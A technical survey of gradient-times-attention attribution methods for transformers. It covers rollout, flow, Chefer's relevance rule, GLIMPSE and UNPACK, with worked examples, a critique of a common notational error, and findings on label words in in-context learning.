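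They compared their head scores with measured knockouts in six vision-language models, and the median rank correlation across words was at least 0.999 in each. The match is this close partly because the target is the word's "layer logit", not the model's final output. They get the layer logit by applying the unembedding to the residual stream right after the head's layer. The head's output changes linearly with the attention weights, so the formula gets that change exactly right. Only the rest of the same layer and a normalization can then introduce an error, whereas the effect of a knockout in an early layer must normally pass through dozens of later layers to reach the final output.

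Wahba and colleagues also measured the effect on the final output by blocking the selected heads from attending to the image while the models captioned COCO photographs. The log-probability of the object words fell by 0.53 to 1.75, depending on the model. Blocking the same number of random heads changed it by at most 0.04. The five other selection criteria they tried all had smaller effects. The plain attention-gradient score wasn't among them, so the comparison doesn't show how much the correction for rescaling contributes.

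### What all value vectors have in common

The plain score also counts output that does not depend on where the head attends. Suppose every vector $u_j$ contains the same component $c$. The weights in a row sum to 1, so the head adds exactly $c$ to its output wherever it attends. Yet each link's score contains the extra term $A_{ij}\,g_i \cdot c$.

GPT-2 has such a component because its heads add a learned bias to every value vector. In the example, a component with $g_i \cdot c = 1$ would raise the three gradients to 1, −1 and 2. The scores would become 0.6, −0.3 and 0.2, moving "When" from a score of zero to the largest score. The rescaled estimates and the gradients before softmax would stay the same, because subtracting $\bar G_i$ removes the shared part.

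The extra term is proportional to the attention weight, so a large shared component makes a map of the scores look more like a map of raw attention, which the gradient was supposed to improve on. In the extreme case, the first position in a prompt can only attend to itself, so its weight is always 1, but this link can still have a large score.

The shared part belongs in a head's total because removing the head removes it too. Scores with $\bar G_i$ subtracted always sum to zero in each row, so they can't be used for that total, but they are better for studying where a head gets its information.

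### Signs and sums over heads

A layer has many heads, and most studies want one number for each pair of tokens in a layer. *Label Words are Anchors* sums the signed scores over the heads and then takes the absolute value:

$$I_l(i,j) = \Big|\sum_h A^{(h,l)}_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A^{(h,l)}_{ij}}\Big|$$

*Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (Xu, Pan et al., 2026) takes the absolute value in each head before averaging over the heads. If one head scores −0.6 for a pair of tokens and another scores +0.5, the first formula gives 0.1, while the sum of absolute values is 1.1. Such opposite signs can occur in GPT-2 small, where one layer contains both a Name Mover and a Negative Name Mover, which push the logit of "Mary" in opposite directions.

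The first formula estimates the size of the layer's net effect, and the second measures the size of the individual heads' effects, even if they oppose each other. *Label Words are Anchors* reports that the two gave quite similar results in its experiments, but they may differ on a task in which heads oppose each other.

Both formulas discard the sign, so they don't distinguish links that hurt the prediction from links that help it. Xu and colleagues chose this deliberately because they average scores over whole steps in long chains of reasoning, where positive and negative contributions could cancel. They acknowledge that signed scores might reveal suppression, but positive and negative scores would need to be averaged separately.

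*GRAF-VLA* (2026), a method for models that control robots, sets negative scores in each head to zero. It then combines the heads, weighting each one according to how much positive score it has relative to its total positive gradient.

Whether it makes sense to keep only the positive scores depends on the target. In the worked example, where the target is the loss, this would keep the 0.1 for "John" and discard "Mary", the token that helps most. Helpful links get positive scores when the target is the logit of the correct word. Wahba and colleagues use this logit as the target, but they subtract the average gradient before dropping the negative values.

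### The loss or a logit as the target

The gradient-based methods that *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reviews explain either a logit or a token's log-likelihood, which is the cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed. The choice affects more than the sign, however. Differentiating the loss with respect to any attention weight $A$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = -(1-p_{w^*})\left[\frac{\partial z_{w^*}}{\partial A} - \sum_{w \ne w^*}\frac{p_w}{1-p_{w^*}}\,\frac{\partial z_w}{\partial A}\right]$$

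The bracket measures how the correct token's logit moves relative to the average of its competitors' logits, weighted by their probabilities. The factor in front shrinks as the correct token's probability rises, from 0.51 at 49% to 0.001 at 99.9%. A link with the same effect on the logits would therefore score 510 times lower at 99.9% than at 49%.

This doesn't matter within one prompt, because every link has the same factor. But uncertain predictions will dominate averages over many prompts. The factor can also distort comparisons between prompts a model gets right and prompts it gets wrong, if its confidence differs between them. Using the probability as the target, as Hao and colleagues do, replaces the factor with $p_{w^*}(1-p_{w^*})$, which is also close to zero when the model is confidently wrong. Using a logit difference as the target avoids the problem.

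Xu and colleagues score each row of the attention matrix using the loss on the token predicted at that row's position. *Label Words are Anchors* uses a single loss for all rows, on the answer at the end of the prompt, so its scores also cover links between earlier tokens that prepare information for the answer. Xu and colleagues' scores show which tokens contribute directly to each prediction, but not how links between earlier tokens prepare information for it.

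These row-by-row scores can't be computed by summing the losses and running one ordinary backward pass, because the gradient at each position would then include its effects on all later predictions. One can instead run a separate backward pass for every token or modify the pass so that no gradient flows between positions. The loss and attention indices are easy to misalign. The model predicts token $t$ at position $t-1$, and the causal mask prevents position $t$ from influencing that prediction, so pairing the loss on token $t$ with the attention of position $t$ would give only zeros.

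### Normalizing and averaging

Xu and colleagues then divide each row by its sum, and *GRAF-VLA* also normalizes rows after combining the heads. This turns the scores into shares, which cancels the factor for the model's confidence but also removes the size of the effect. A row with scores of 0.6 and 0.1 and a row with scores of 0.006 and 0.001 both become 0.86 and 0.14, so a position that hardly affects the prediction can look as important as one that affects it strongly.

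Studies that compare whole segments of text usually average the scores over all pairs of tokens between two segments. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark of causal reasoning, comparing the evidence for an answer with the rest of the passage. When Qwen3-4B correctly identified a cause or an effect, the average score from the evidence to the selected option was 0.169, against 0.095 from the other text. A segment's total score also depends on its length, so the other text has the higher total if it is more than 1.8 times as long as the evidence.

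The five averages that Li and colleagues report for each condition add up to 1, so they are shares too. If they normalized the scores separately for each prompt, differences in confidence between correct and incorrect answers would cancel. If they normalized after averaging over prompts, the least confident answers would still count the most.

### A transpose in the wrong place

Several papers write the score as $A^{\top}\,\partial L/\partial A$. Read literally, this is a matrix product, which is different from multiplying each weight by its own gradient.

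The transpose comes from Michel and colleagues' formula for a whole head, where it is correct because the head's output and its gradient are vectors. Hao and colleagues restated this formula as $A_h^{\top}\,\partial L/\partial A_h$ to compare it with their method, but they defined $A_h$ as the attention matrix. Their own attribution score uses the element-wise product, $\odot$.

*WisdoM* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a method for judging sentiment from text and images, prints $\sum_h |A^{\top}\,\partial L/\partial A|$ as a score for each element of the attention matrix, citing Michel and colleagues and *Label Words are Anchors*. *METER* prints the same expression and refers to *Label Words are Anchors* for details, although the December 2023 version of that paper has the element-wise product. *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety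 Understanding* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints the correct form, with $\odot$.

For a whole head, the slip is harmless if the reader treats both matrices as long vectors. Their dot product is the sum of all the link scores, which equals Michel and colleagues' quantity. It is also the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix product. For single links, the matrix product is wrong. Its entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is

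$$\big(A^{\top}G\big)_{jk} = \sum_i A_{ij}\,G_{ik}$$

This multiplies the weight on one token by the gradient for another and sums the products over all reading positions. In the worked example, the final position's row would contribute 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2 to the entry for "When" and "Mary". That value is twice the size of any actual score and doesn't correspond to any attention link.

Both matrices have the same square shape, so a program that makes this mistake runs without an error. With a causal mask, the mistake can be detected by checking the entries above the diagonal. The attention weights there are zero, so the element-wise product is zero too, while the matrix product generally is not. Both *WisdoM* and *METER* describe the entry $(i,j)$ as the flow from token $j$ to token $i$, which fits only the element-wise product, so the printed formula is probably a notational error and may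 not reflect what their code computes.

### Computing the scores

The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass:

```
input: a prompt of n tokens and an answer token w

1. Embed the prompt and track gradients from the embeddings onward.
2. Run the layers in order. In each layer l:
       A[l] = softmax(masked attention scores)   # heads x n x n
       keep A[l] in memory and request its gradient
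       use A[l] to compute the output of the heads
3. T = -ln p(w) at the last position             # or a logit difference
4. Run one backward pass from T:
       G[l] = gradient of T with respect to A[l]
5. S[l] = A[l] * G[l]                            # entry by entry

output: S[l][h, i, j], the score of each link
```

The request in step 2 is necessary because software such as PyTorch normally discards the gradients of intermediate results after using them. In the last layer, only the row for the final position can have nonzero scores, since no later layer moves information from the other positions to the final one. For the 14-token prompt, that leaves 14 of the 105 links in each of that layer's heads. As a further check, if a head's output is multiplied by a switch, the derivative with respect to the switch should equal the sum of the head's scores, up to rounding.

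Memory is the main obstacle for long prompts. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, each head's attention matrix contains $n^2$ numbers. Many models with seven or eight billion parameters have 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads. At two bytes per number, their attention matrices take up about 2 GB for 1,000 tokens and 205 GB for 10,000 tokens, while the model's parameters take up only about 14 to 16 GB. Storing all the gradients doubles the memory needed for the matrices.

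The gradients don't all have to be in memory at once, because the backward pass reaches the layers one at a time. A program can multiply each layer's gradients by its attention weights, save the summary it needs and discard the rest. It can also store only the input to each layer and recompute the attention weights when the backward pass gets there. Peak memory for 10,000 tokens then falls to about 13 GB for one layer's attention weights and gradients, plus the stored inputs.

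Most current software never creates the full attention matrix. Fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention, which appeared in 2022, process the matrix in small blocks in the GPU's fast on-chip memory, adding each block's contribution to the output and then discarding the block. This saves time and memory, but leaves no attention matrix whose gradient the program could request. The simplest solution is to switch to a slower implementation, called "eager" attention in Hugging Face's Transformers library, that builds the full matrix.

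Alternatively, a program can run the fused kernel and save four short vectors per head and position: the query, the key, the value, and the gradient with respect to the head's averaged value vector. From these it can recompute the weight and the gradient for any link, because the gradient $g_i \cdot W_O v_j$ equals $(W_O^{\top} g_i) \cdot v_j$. With vectors of 128 numbers, this takes about 10 GB for 10,000 tokens in the 1,024-head model, and the storage grows linearly with prompt length instead of quadratically.

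FlashAttention's backward pass already performs most of this computation. For each block, it recomputes the weights $A_{ij}$ and the gradients $G_{ij}$, subtracts $\bar G_i$ and multiplies the result by $A_{ij}$ to get the gradient before softmax. It discards these values after using them to compute the gradients for the queries and keys. A modified kernel could add up the scores for chosen groups of tokens before discarding the values, without storing the full matrix.

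## From links in each layer to input tokens

In the first layer, each position holds only the embedding of its own token, so a link score there applies to an input token. In later layers, a position also holds what earlier heads and MLPs have written to it, and a link score covers the whole mixture. For example, the S-Inhibition heads in the Mary-and-John circuit read from the second "John" that the name is a repeat. That information also depends on the first "John", but the link score is assigned entirely to the position of the second.

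*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimates how strongly BERT mixes tokens. It measures the size of the gradient of a position's vector with respect to each input embedding, then converts these sizes to shares that sum to 1. A token's median share of the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share at 30% of positions. Yet a linear map could identify the original token from 93% of the last-layer vectors, so a position can keep a clear trace of its own token while most of its content comes from others. Because of this mixing, each layer may read a different mixture of tokens at the same position, so adding up the attention that the position receives in all layers is misleading.

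*Telling BERT's full story* (2020) applies the same gradient measure to individual heads. It calculates how much each position in the previous layer contributes to a head's output, and separately how much each input token contributes. Most methods that explain a whole prediction instead join the links in successive layers into paths. For example, Hao and colleagues draw the highest-scoring links as a tree, while the methods below compute a number for every token.

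### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to join the layers using attention weights alone. Both treat the model as a graph, with a node for each position in each layer and an edge for each attention link, averaged over heads. The residual stream also carries a position's existing content forward, so they average each attention matrix with the identity matrix:

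$$M_l = \tfrac{1}{2}A_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices, from the last layer down to the first. Each entry of the product is the sum of the weights of all paths from a token to a final position, and a path's weight is the product of its edge weights. A path with edge weights of 0.5 and 0.4 contributes 0.2.

Attention flow treats the links as pipes with limited capacity and computes the maximum flow between the final position and each token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, which is 0.4 in this case. Paths that share a link also share its capacity, so their flows can't simply be added. The method takes a lot of computation, which grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

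Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model they had trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. The rank correlation with token ablation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. For a DistilBERT model that classifies sentiment, they compared the scores with input gradients instead, and the correlations were low, at 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14 respectively.

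Neither model had a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a decoder both methods favor early tokens, because more positions can read them. Suppose a prompt has three tokens and every position attends equally to all the positions it can read. After one layer, rollout attributes 17% of the last position to each of the first two tokens. After two layers the shares are 32% and 24%, and after 12 layers they are 94% and 5%, even though attention is spread evenly in every layer. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions each position can read.

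Rollout and flow also give the same map for every target. On the Mary-and-John prompt, the map for "Mary" would be the same as the map for "John".

### Chefer's relevance rule

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, made the map depend on the target by replacing attention weights with attention-gradient scores. In each layer, they set negative scores to zero and average the rest over the heads:

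$$\bar A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\nabla A_h \odot A_h\big)^+$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads and $\nabla A_h$ is the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to the attention weights of head $h$. A relevance matrix $R$ starts as the identity, since each position initially holds only its own token. The method then updates it layer by layer, from the first to the last:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

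Row $i$ of $R$ lists the relevance of every token to position $i$. In a decoder, the last row explains the next token.

Chefer and colleagues tested the rule on an image classifier, an object detector and models that answer questions about pictures, but not on decoder-only language models. For the image classifier, they deleted image patches in order of relevance and measured how fast accuracy fell. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, was 17.3 with their rule and 20.1 with rollout.

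*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) adapts the rule to models that generate text, using the cross-entropy loss on selected output tokens as the target. It describes links with large positive gradients as useful for the prediction, but this is true only for gradients of the negated loss.

### A two-layer example

Suppose a model with two layers completes the prompt "Paris is in", and the target is the logit of "France". Each layer has one head. The positive scores are invented:

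$$\bar A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0 & 0\\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0.1 & 0.6 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The strongest links form a path. In layer 1, the position of "is" reads from "Paris" with a score of 0.5. In layer 2, the position of "in" reads from "is" with a score of 0.6. After the first update, the rows of $R$ are (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 1, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 1). The second update adds 0.1 times the first row and 0.6 times the second row to the third, which gives

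$$(0.1,\ 0.1,\ 1) + 0.1\,(1,\ 0,\ 0) + 0.6\,(0.5,\ 1,\ 0) = (0.5,\ 0.7,\ 1)$$

The rule therefore ranks "is" above "Paris". Expanding the two updates shows where the numbers come from:

$$(I + \bar A_2)(I + \bar A_1) = I + \bar A_1 + \bar A_2 + \bar A_2\bar A_1$$

The two middle matrices contribute paths with one attention link, and the product contributes paths with two. Doubling the target doubles every gradient, so the one-link terms double and the two-link terms quadruple.

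| | "Paris" | "is" |
|---|---|---|
| One-link terms | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Two-link terms | 0.3 | 0 |
| Relevance | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Relevance after doubling the target | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Contribution with attention weights frozen | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Doubling the target reverses the ranking without changing the model. The target's scale is partly a convention, since expressing log-probabilities in bits instead of nats multiplies every score by 1.44. Averaging over 32 heads instead of summing has a similar effect, dividing one-link terms by 32 and two-link terms by 1,024. Chefer and colleagues note that the accumulated scores are typically small. They normalize these scores when combining text and images, but not in the rule for ordinary self-attention.

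Each gradient already accounts for everything downstream. The score of 0.5 for the link from "is" to "Paris" estimates that link's effect on the final logit, including its effect through layer 2, so multiplying the score by 0.6 counts layer 2 again.

The last row of the table gives the correct first-order contributions for a simplified model with frozen attention weights and no MLPs or layer normalization. In that model, the layer-2 score of 0.6 measures everything that "in" reads from the position of "is". Of this, 0.5 came from "Paris" in layer 1, leaving 0.1 for "is" itself. Adding the remaining links gives 0.7 for "Paris" and 0.2 for "is". Chefer's rule counts the full 0.6 toward "is" and also adds 0.3 to "Paris".

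*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces Grad-ELLM, a method for decoder-only models that avoids the product by not chaining layers. In each layer, it scores what the last position reads from every other position, using a smoother weighting than softmax, and then combines the layers. With ordinary link scores, adding up the last position's links would give 0.2 for "Paris" and 0.7 for "is". The total of 0.9 is correct, but 0.5 of it is assigned to the wrong token.

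### The cost of discarding negative scores

Setting negative scores to zero makes a token that lowers the target look the same as one that has no effect. On the Mary-and-John prompt, the Negative Name Movers' links to "Mary" would disappear from the map. Chefer's rule removes negative values in each head before averaging, so it can also reverse the sign of a layer's net effect. If a pair of tokens scores +0.5 in one head and −0.6 in another, the layer lowers the target by 0.1, but the map shows +0.25.

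Keeping only the positive part of each score also prevents noise from cancelling. If an irrelevant link's score is normally distributed around zero, its positive part averages 0.4 standard deviations. These averages add up over layers, so irrelevant tokens can accumulate substantial relevance in a deep model.

Keeping the signs would not be enough to fix the rule. Suppose a harmful path has two links, and cutting either would raise the target by 0.5. Each link then scores −0.5, but their product is +0.25, so the path would appear helpful. A rule for signed paths must apply the gradient only once.

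### Generalized Attention Flow

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) apply the maximum-flow idea to gradients in *Generalized Attention Flow*. They compare three choices for the capacity of a link: its attention weight, the positive part of its gradient, or the positive part of the attention-gradient score, each averaged over heads. Extra nodes at the two ends of the graph connect to all final positions and all input tokens, so one calculation gives a flow through every token.

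The maximum total flow has a single value, but many different flows can reach it. Suppose the final position can send one unit to a position in the layer below, which can pass up to one unit to each of two tokens. The maximum is one unit, and any split of that unit between the two tokens reaches it. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found this ambiguity in every sentence they tried. They built the same network in both directions, from tokens to output and from output to tokens, and the two solutions assigned different importance to the tokens.

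Their remedy is a logarithmic barrier. Write $F$ for the total flow, $f_e$ for the flow through link $e$ and $u_e$ for its capacity. Instead of maximizing $F$ alone, they maximize

$$F + \mu\sum_e\big[\ln f_e + \ln(u_e - f_e)\big]$$

with a small positive $\mu$. The added terms fall toward minus infinity as a link's flow approaches zero or its capacity, which keeps the solution away from both limits and makes it unique. In the example, the two tokens receive equal amounts. The barrier selects one of many near-optimal flows by a mathematical criterion, however, and nothing about the model makes that flow more accurate than another.

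Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is their average contribution to the payoff over all possible groups of the other players. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, had claimed this property for the original attention flow. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht object that those flows are not unique, as Shapley values must be.

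The new proof is correct but shows little about the model. It computes the flow once, for the complete graph, and defines the payoff of a group of tokens as the sum of their flows. Adding a token always raises the payoff by that token's flow, so its average contribution, which is its Shapley value, equals its flow. The same construction would turn any list of scores into Shapley values, even random ones. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022), which extends attention flow to decoders, calls the equivalent result for its own method "trivial". A more informative payoff would measure the model's output with only the group's tokens present.

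The benchmarks used BERT classifiers on five datasets. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked between 10% and 90% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and averaged the drop in the probability of the predicted class. A larger average drop is better.

| Dataset | Flow with attention × gradient | Flow with gradient only | Flow with attention only | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.427 | 0.412 | 0.371 | 0.405 |
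| IMDB | 0.498 | 0.491 | 0.313 | 0.371 |
| Amazon | 0.439 | 0.421 | 0.388 | 0.434 |
| AG News | 0.398 | 0.366 | 0.352 | 0.393 |
| Yelp | 0.429 | 0.396 | 0.398 | 0.443 |

The method beats the best other method by a large margin on IMDB but by only 0.005 on Amazon and AG News. It loses on Yelp, which Azarkhalili and Libbrecht attribute to slang and typos in the reviews. Attention × gradient beats attention alone on every dataset, so the gradient clearly helps. It is less clear whether the flow calculation helps, because the comparison includes an earlier method by Chefer and colleagues but not the rule $R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$. Testing against that rule would show whether maximum flow improves on chaining the same scores.

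The calculation took 2.3 seconds for a ten-word sentence, compared with 0.15 seconds for rollout, and the time grows with the length of the text. The published software supports only encoder models such as BERT.

### GLIMPSE: weighting heads and layers

Chefer's rule can fail badly in a deep generative model. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) applied it to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, and compared the resulting maps with records of where people looked to answer the same questions. The rank correlation was −0.153, worse than the 0.015 for raw attention. Applying the rule to only the last 12 layers raised its correlation to 0.171. Shen concludes that noise from early layers accumulates and obscures the useful scores.

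GLIMPSE keeps the positive attention-gradient scores but weights the heads and layers. For each head, it averages the attention weights over all links, giving more influence to links with large positive gradients. A head gets a high value if it attends strongly to positions where more attention would raise the target. A softmax turns these values into head weights. GLIMPSE uses them to combine the heads, then rescales each row to sum to 1, which gives a matrix $E_l$ for layer $l$.

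Each layer's weight $\alpha_l$ is the product of two factors, rescaled so that all the layer weights sum to 1. One factor is the total size of the layer's attention gradients. The other is a fixed preference for later layers, which grows exponentially with depth. The relevance matrix again starts as the identity, and the update is

$$R \leftarrow R + (I + \alpha_l E_l)R$$

For an answer of several words, GLIMPSE runs one backward pass per generated token and takes a weighted average of the resulting maps. A token's map gets more weight if the model was confident in that token and if the token depended on both the question and the image.

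This raised the correlation with human attention to 0.250. GLIMPSE also beat the other methods when Shen deleted the highest-scoring parts of the image and measured the model's loss of confidence. Most of the gain in correlation came from the fixed preference for later layers, which at Shen's setting puts 91% of its weight on the last 12 of the model's 64 layers. Without this preference, the correlation fell to −0.167, about as low as with Chefer's plain rule. By comparison, the correlation was still 0.234 when a simple average replaced the head weights, and 0.213 without the gradient-based layer factor.

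The normalization also keeps the target's scale from affecting the ranking, since doubling the target leaves $E_l$ and $\alpha_l$ unchanged. But it makes the two-link terms small. Because the layer weights sum to 1 and the update adds $R$ twice in each layer, the two-link terms total less than a quarter of the one-link terms. GLIMPSE is therefore close to a weighted sum of separate layer maps, dominated by the late layers, where positions hold the most mixed content.

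### Routes without attention gradients

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace a prediction using only a forward pass. Their graph has edges for the residual stream and the MLPs as well as for attention links. At each node, the model adds several vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$ to get a sum $y$, and the method measures how close each one is to that sum:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\ 0\big)$$

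The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute values. Each edge's importance is its vector's proximity divided by the total proximity of all the vectors. For example, if the vectors are (3, 0) and (−1, 0), their sum is (2, 0). The first has a proximity of 1 and the second 0, so the first gets all the importance. The method starts at the top of the last position's residual stream and works downward, keeping only edges whose importance is above a threshold.

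Ferrando and Voita treat the attention weights as constants, so the routes show what the heads carried but not why they attended to those positions. The importance scores also don't show whether a vector raises or lowers the logit of the correct word. A vector that lowers it can still get a high score if it is close to the sum at its node.

On Mary-and-John prompts, the routes in GPT-2 small consisted largely of the heads that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. They also included other heads that the model uses for many kinds of text. Most of these disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for prompts with three different names. Finding the routes for 50 prompts took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated patching method. Because the method needs no second prompt, they could also apply it to ordinary text. In Llama 2, heads that attend to the previous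 token and heads that join the pieces of a word were among the most important in their layers.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* goes further with UNPACK, which decomposes MLPs and follows the influences on where attention goes. It views both attention and MLPs as lookups. In an MLP, a neuron's input weights act as a key, and its output weights act as the value that the neuron adds to the stream. Starting from the target logit, UNPACK works backward in steps:

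1. It gives each component credit for how much its output at the last position raises or lowers the logit.
2. It divides a head's credit among the positions the head reads from, and an MLP's credit among its neurons.
3. It passes this credit to the earlier components that supplied the head's queries, keys and values or activated the neurons.
4. It repeats the last two steps until all the credit reaches the input embeddings.

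The credit can be negative because the first step uses the direction of the target logit. No step requires a gradient or an intervention.

On 100 Mary-and-John prompts, versions that followed only the keys ranked the correct name highest in 1% to 21% of cases, compared with 51% to 97% for versions that followed queries, keys and values. Some failures occurred because credit accumulated on the first token, the attention sink. Excluding that token raised the ranges to 38% to 58% and 98% to 99%, respectively, but most of the difference remained.

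UNPACK also distinguishes the two occurrences of "John". When the target was the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary", the first "John" got 22.2% of the total positive credit and the second only 7.3%. An unrelated name in the second position got 8.7%. This fits the circuit, in which the second "John" triggers suppression of the name.

Some of the rules are conventions, however. The best version splits a head's credit equally among queries, keys and values. After the first step, it divides credit according to how closely a value matches the component's output, rather than by its effect on the target. All the tests used this one task. The number of possible paths also grows rapidly with depth.

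### What link-based maps leave out

Attention links alone don't show how much of a position's content comes through the residual stream, so maps that use only these links rely on an assumption. Rollout assigns the residual stream half the weight in every layer, and Chefer's rule assigns it a weight of 1. In the "Paris is in" example, "in" had a relevance of 1, the highest of the three tokens, solely because $R$ started as the identity. *GRAF-VLA*, which adopts GLIMPSE's weights and update, subtracts the diagonal of the final matrix to remove this self-relevance. Generalized Attention Flow has no edge for the residual stream, so all flow must pass through an attention link in every layer. Information flow routes instead compare the actual residual vector with the sum at each node.

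Link-based maps also leave out the MLPs between an input token and a deep link. They assume that each position passes on information from the input tokens in the same proportions it received, but an MLP can amplify information from one token and erase information from another. The gradient in a link score accounts for the MLPs after the link but not for those before it. For example, on one prompt, the strongest path UNPACK found into the values of an S-Inhibition head ran from the second "John" through the first layer's MLP at the same position.

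Third, link scores omit part of a token's influence on where attention goes. They include this influence only when it passes through an earlier attention link. But a token can also affect queries and keys through the residual stream and MLPs at its own position, and no link score captures that effect. For example, the final "to" in the Mary-and-John prompt helps determine every head's query at that position. In the first layer, all queries and keys come directly from the embeddings.

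Gradient × input includes all three kinds of influence in its first-order estimate. If a link-based map differs greatly from that estimate, the map may be missing an influence, but the difference doesn't show the route that influence takes.

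## What researchers have found with the scores

Most published findings come from a simpler use of the scores than these maps. Researchers sort the tokens of a prompt into groups, average the scores over all links from one group to another, and compare the averages layer by layer. Later work follows *Label Words are Anchors*, by Wang and colleagues (not the group that traced the Mary-and-John circuit).

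### Label words as anchors

Language models can learn a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, called demonstrations, without any change to their parameters. This is known as in-context learning. A prompt might contain one film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", another followed by "Sentiment: Negative", and a third followed by "Sentiment:", where the model has to supply the label. Wang and colleagues studied how information gets from the demonstrations to that final position.

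They studied GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, on four classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), the type of answer a question requires (TREC), the topic of news articles (AGNews) and the emotion in a dialogue (EmoC). Each prompt had one demonstration per class, so between two and six. They used 1,000 test inputs and averaged the results over five random seeds.

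For each layer $l$, they computed $I_l(i,j)$, the size of the layer's net score for reading from position $j$ at position $i$. With $p_1, \dots, p_C$ for the positions of the label words and $q$ for the final position, they then took three averages:

- $S_{wp}$ averages $I_l(p_k, j)$ over the links into label words from the text before them.
- $S_{pq}$ averages $I_l(q, p_k)$ over the links from label words to the final position.
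- $S_{ww}$ averages all other links and serves as a baseline.

In the early layers, $S_{wp}$ was high and $S_{pq}$ was low. $S_{wp}$ then fell with depth, and $S_{pq}$ became by far the largest of the three scores. Both were usually above $S_{ww}$. Wang and colleagues concluded that label words, which they call anchors, collect information from the demonstrations in the early layers and supply it to the prediction in the later ones.

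Part of this pattern would appear in any transformer, because in the last layer only links into the final position can have nonzero scores. $S_{wp}$ must therefore be zero there, however the model uses the label words. $S_{ww}$ shrinks too, because most of the links in that average can no longer affect the loss.

The size of this effect can be estimated for SST-2, where prompts average about 37 tokens. A prompt of that length has 2 links from label words to the final position, about 25 links into label words and about 639 others, of which only 34 lead to the final position. If every link into the final position had the same score in the last layer, $S_{pq}$ would still be 19 times as large as $S_{ww}$ and make up 95% of the three averages combined. The other links into the final position would be a fairer baseline for the late layers. The early layers are more informative because the architecture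 doesn't force links into label words to score higher than other links there.

### Blocking the links into label words

Wang and colleagues tested the early-layer claim by zeroing the attention weights from label words to all earlier tokens, in either the first five layers or the last five. For comparison, they did the same to random non-label words. In both GPT2-XL and GPT-J (6 billion parameters), they measured how often the model still predicted the same label and how much its five most likely next words overlapped with the original five.

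Cutting off the label words in the first five layers changed the output substantially. Cutting them off in the last five layers, or cutting off random words instead, made almost no difference. On one AGNews article, the model still ranked "World" above the other three labels after the early cut, but its list of most likely next words changed from "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human" to a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A".

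Part of the contrast between early and late layers is again guaranteed, because cutting links into label words in the last layer can't change the prediction. The comparison with random words in the first five layers is better evidence because it keeps the layers the same and changes only which words are cut off from earlier text.

Results were similar for prompts with two demonstrations per class, and for LLaMA-33B on SST-2 with "A" and "B" as the labels. Unlike a word such as "Positive", which itself indicates something about the task, these letters get their meaning only from the demonstrations. GPT2-XL and GPT-J did about as well as guessing with such labels, but LLaMA-33B reached 83.0% accuracy with eight demonstrations per class.

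### From the label words to the prediction

The evidence that later layers read from the label words is mostly correlational. For each layer, Wang and colleagues added up the attention weights from the final position to each label word across all heads. They used AUC-ROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, to measure how well these sums predicted the label the model chose. The score came close to 0.8 in the deep layers of both models.

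This test uses raw attention weights, so it doesn't check the attention-gradient scores. It also doesn't show that the attention causes the prediction. A late head might attend to "Positive" because earlier layers have already determined that label, and the head's own output might have little effect. Wang and colleagues also add up the amount by which each layer's AUC-ROC exceeds 0.5 and treat the running total as the contribution of the layers so far, but a sum of correlations can't measure a contribution.

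Their re-weighting experiment does change the links, multiplying each attention weight from the final position to a label word by $e^{\beta}$, with a separate $\beta$ for every head, layer and class. They trained these multipliers on four extra labeled examples per class without changing the model's parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Prompt | SST-2 | TREC | AGNews | EmoC | Average |
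|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration per class | 61.28 | 57.56 | 73.32 | 15.44 | 51.90 |
| Five demonstrations per class (three for AGNews) | 64.75 | 60.40 | 52.52 | 9.80 | 46.87 |
| One per class, with re-weighting | 90.07 | 60.92 | 81.94 | 41.64 | 68.64 |

Adding the extra examples to the prompt lowered the average, while training the multipliers on them raised it by almost 17 points. SST-2 and EmoC account for 82% of that gain. On EmoC, the unmodified model scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among four labels, which suggests a strong bias toward the wrong labels. A trained multiplier for each label can correct such a bias.

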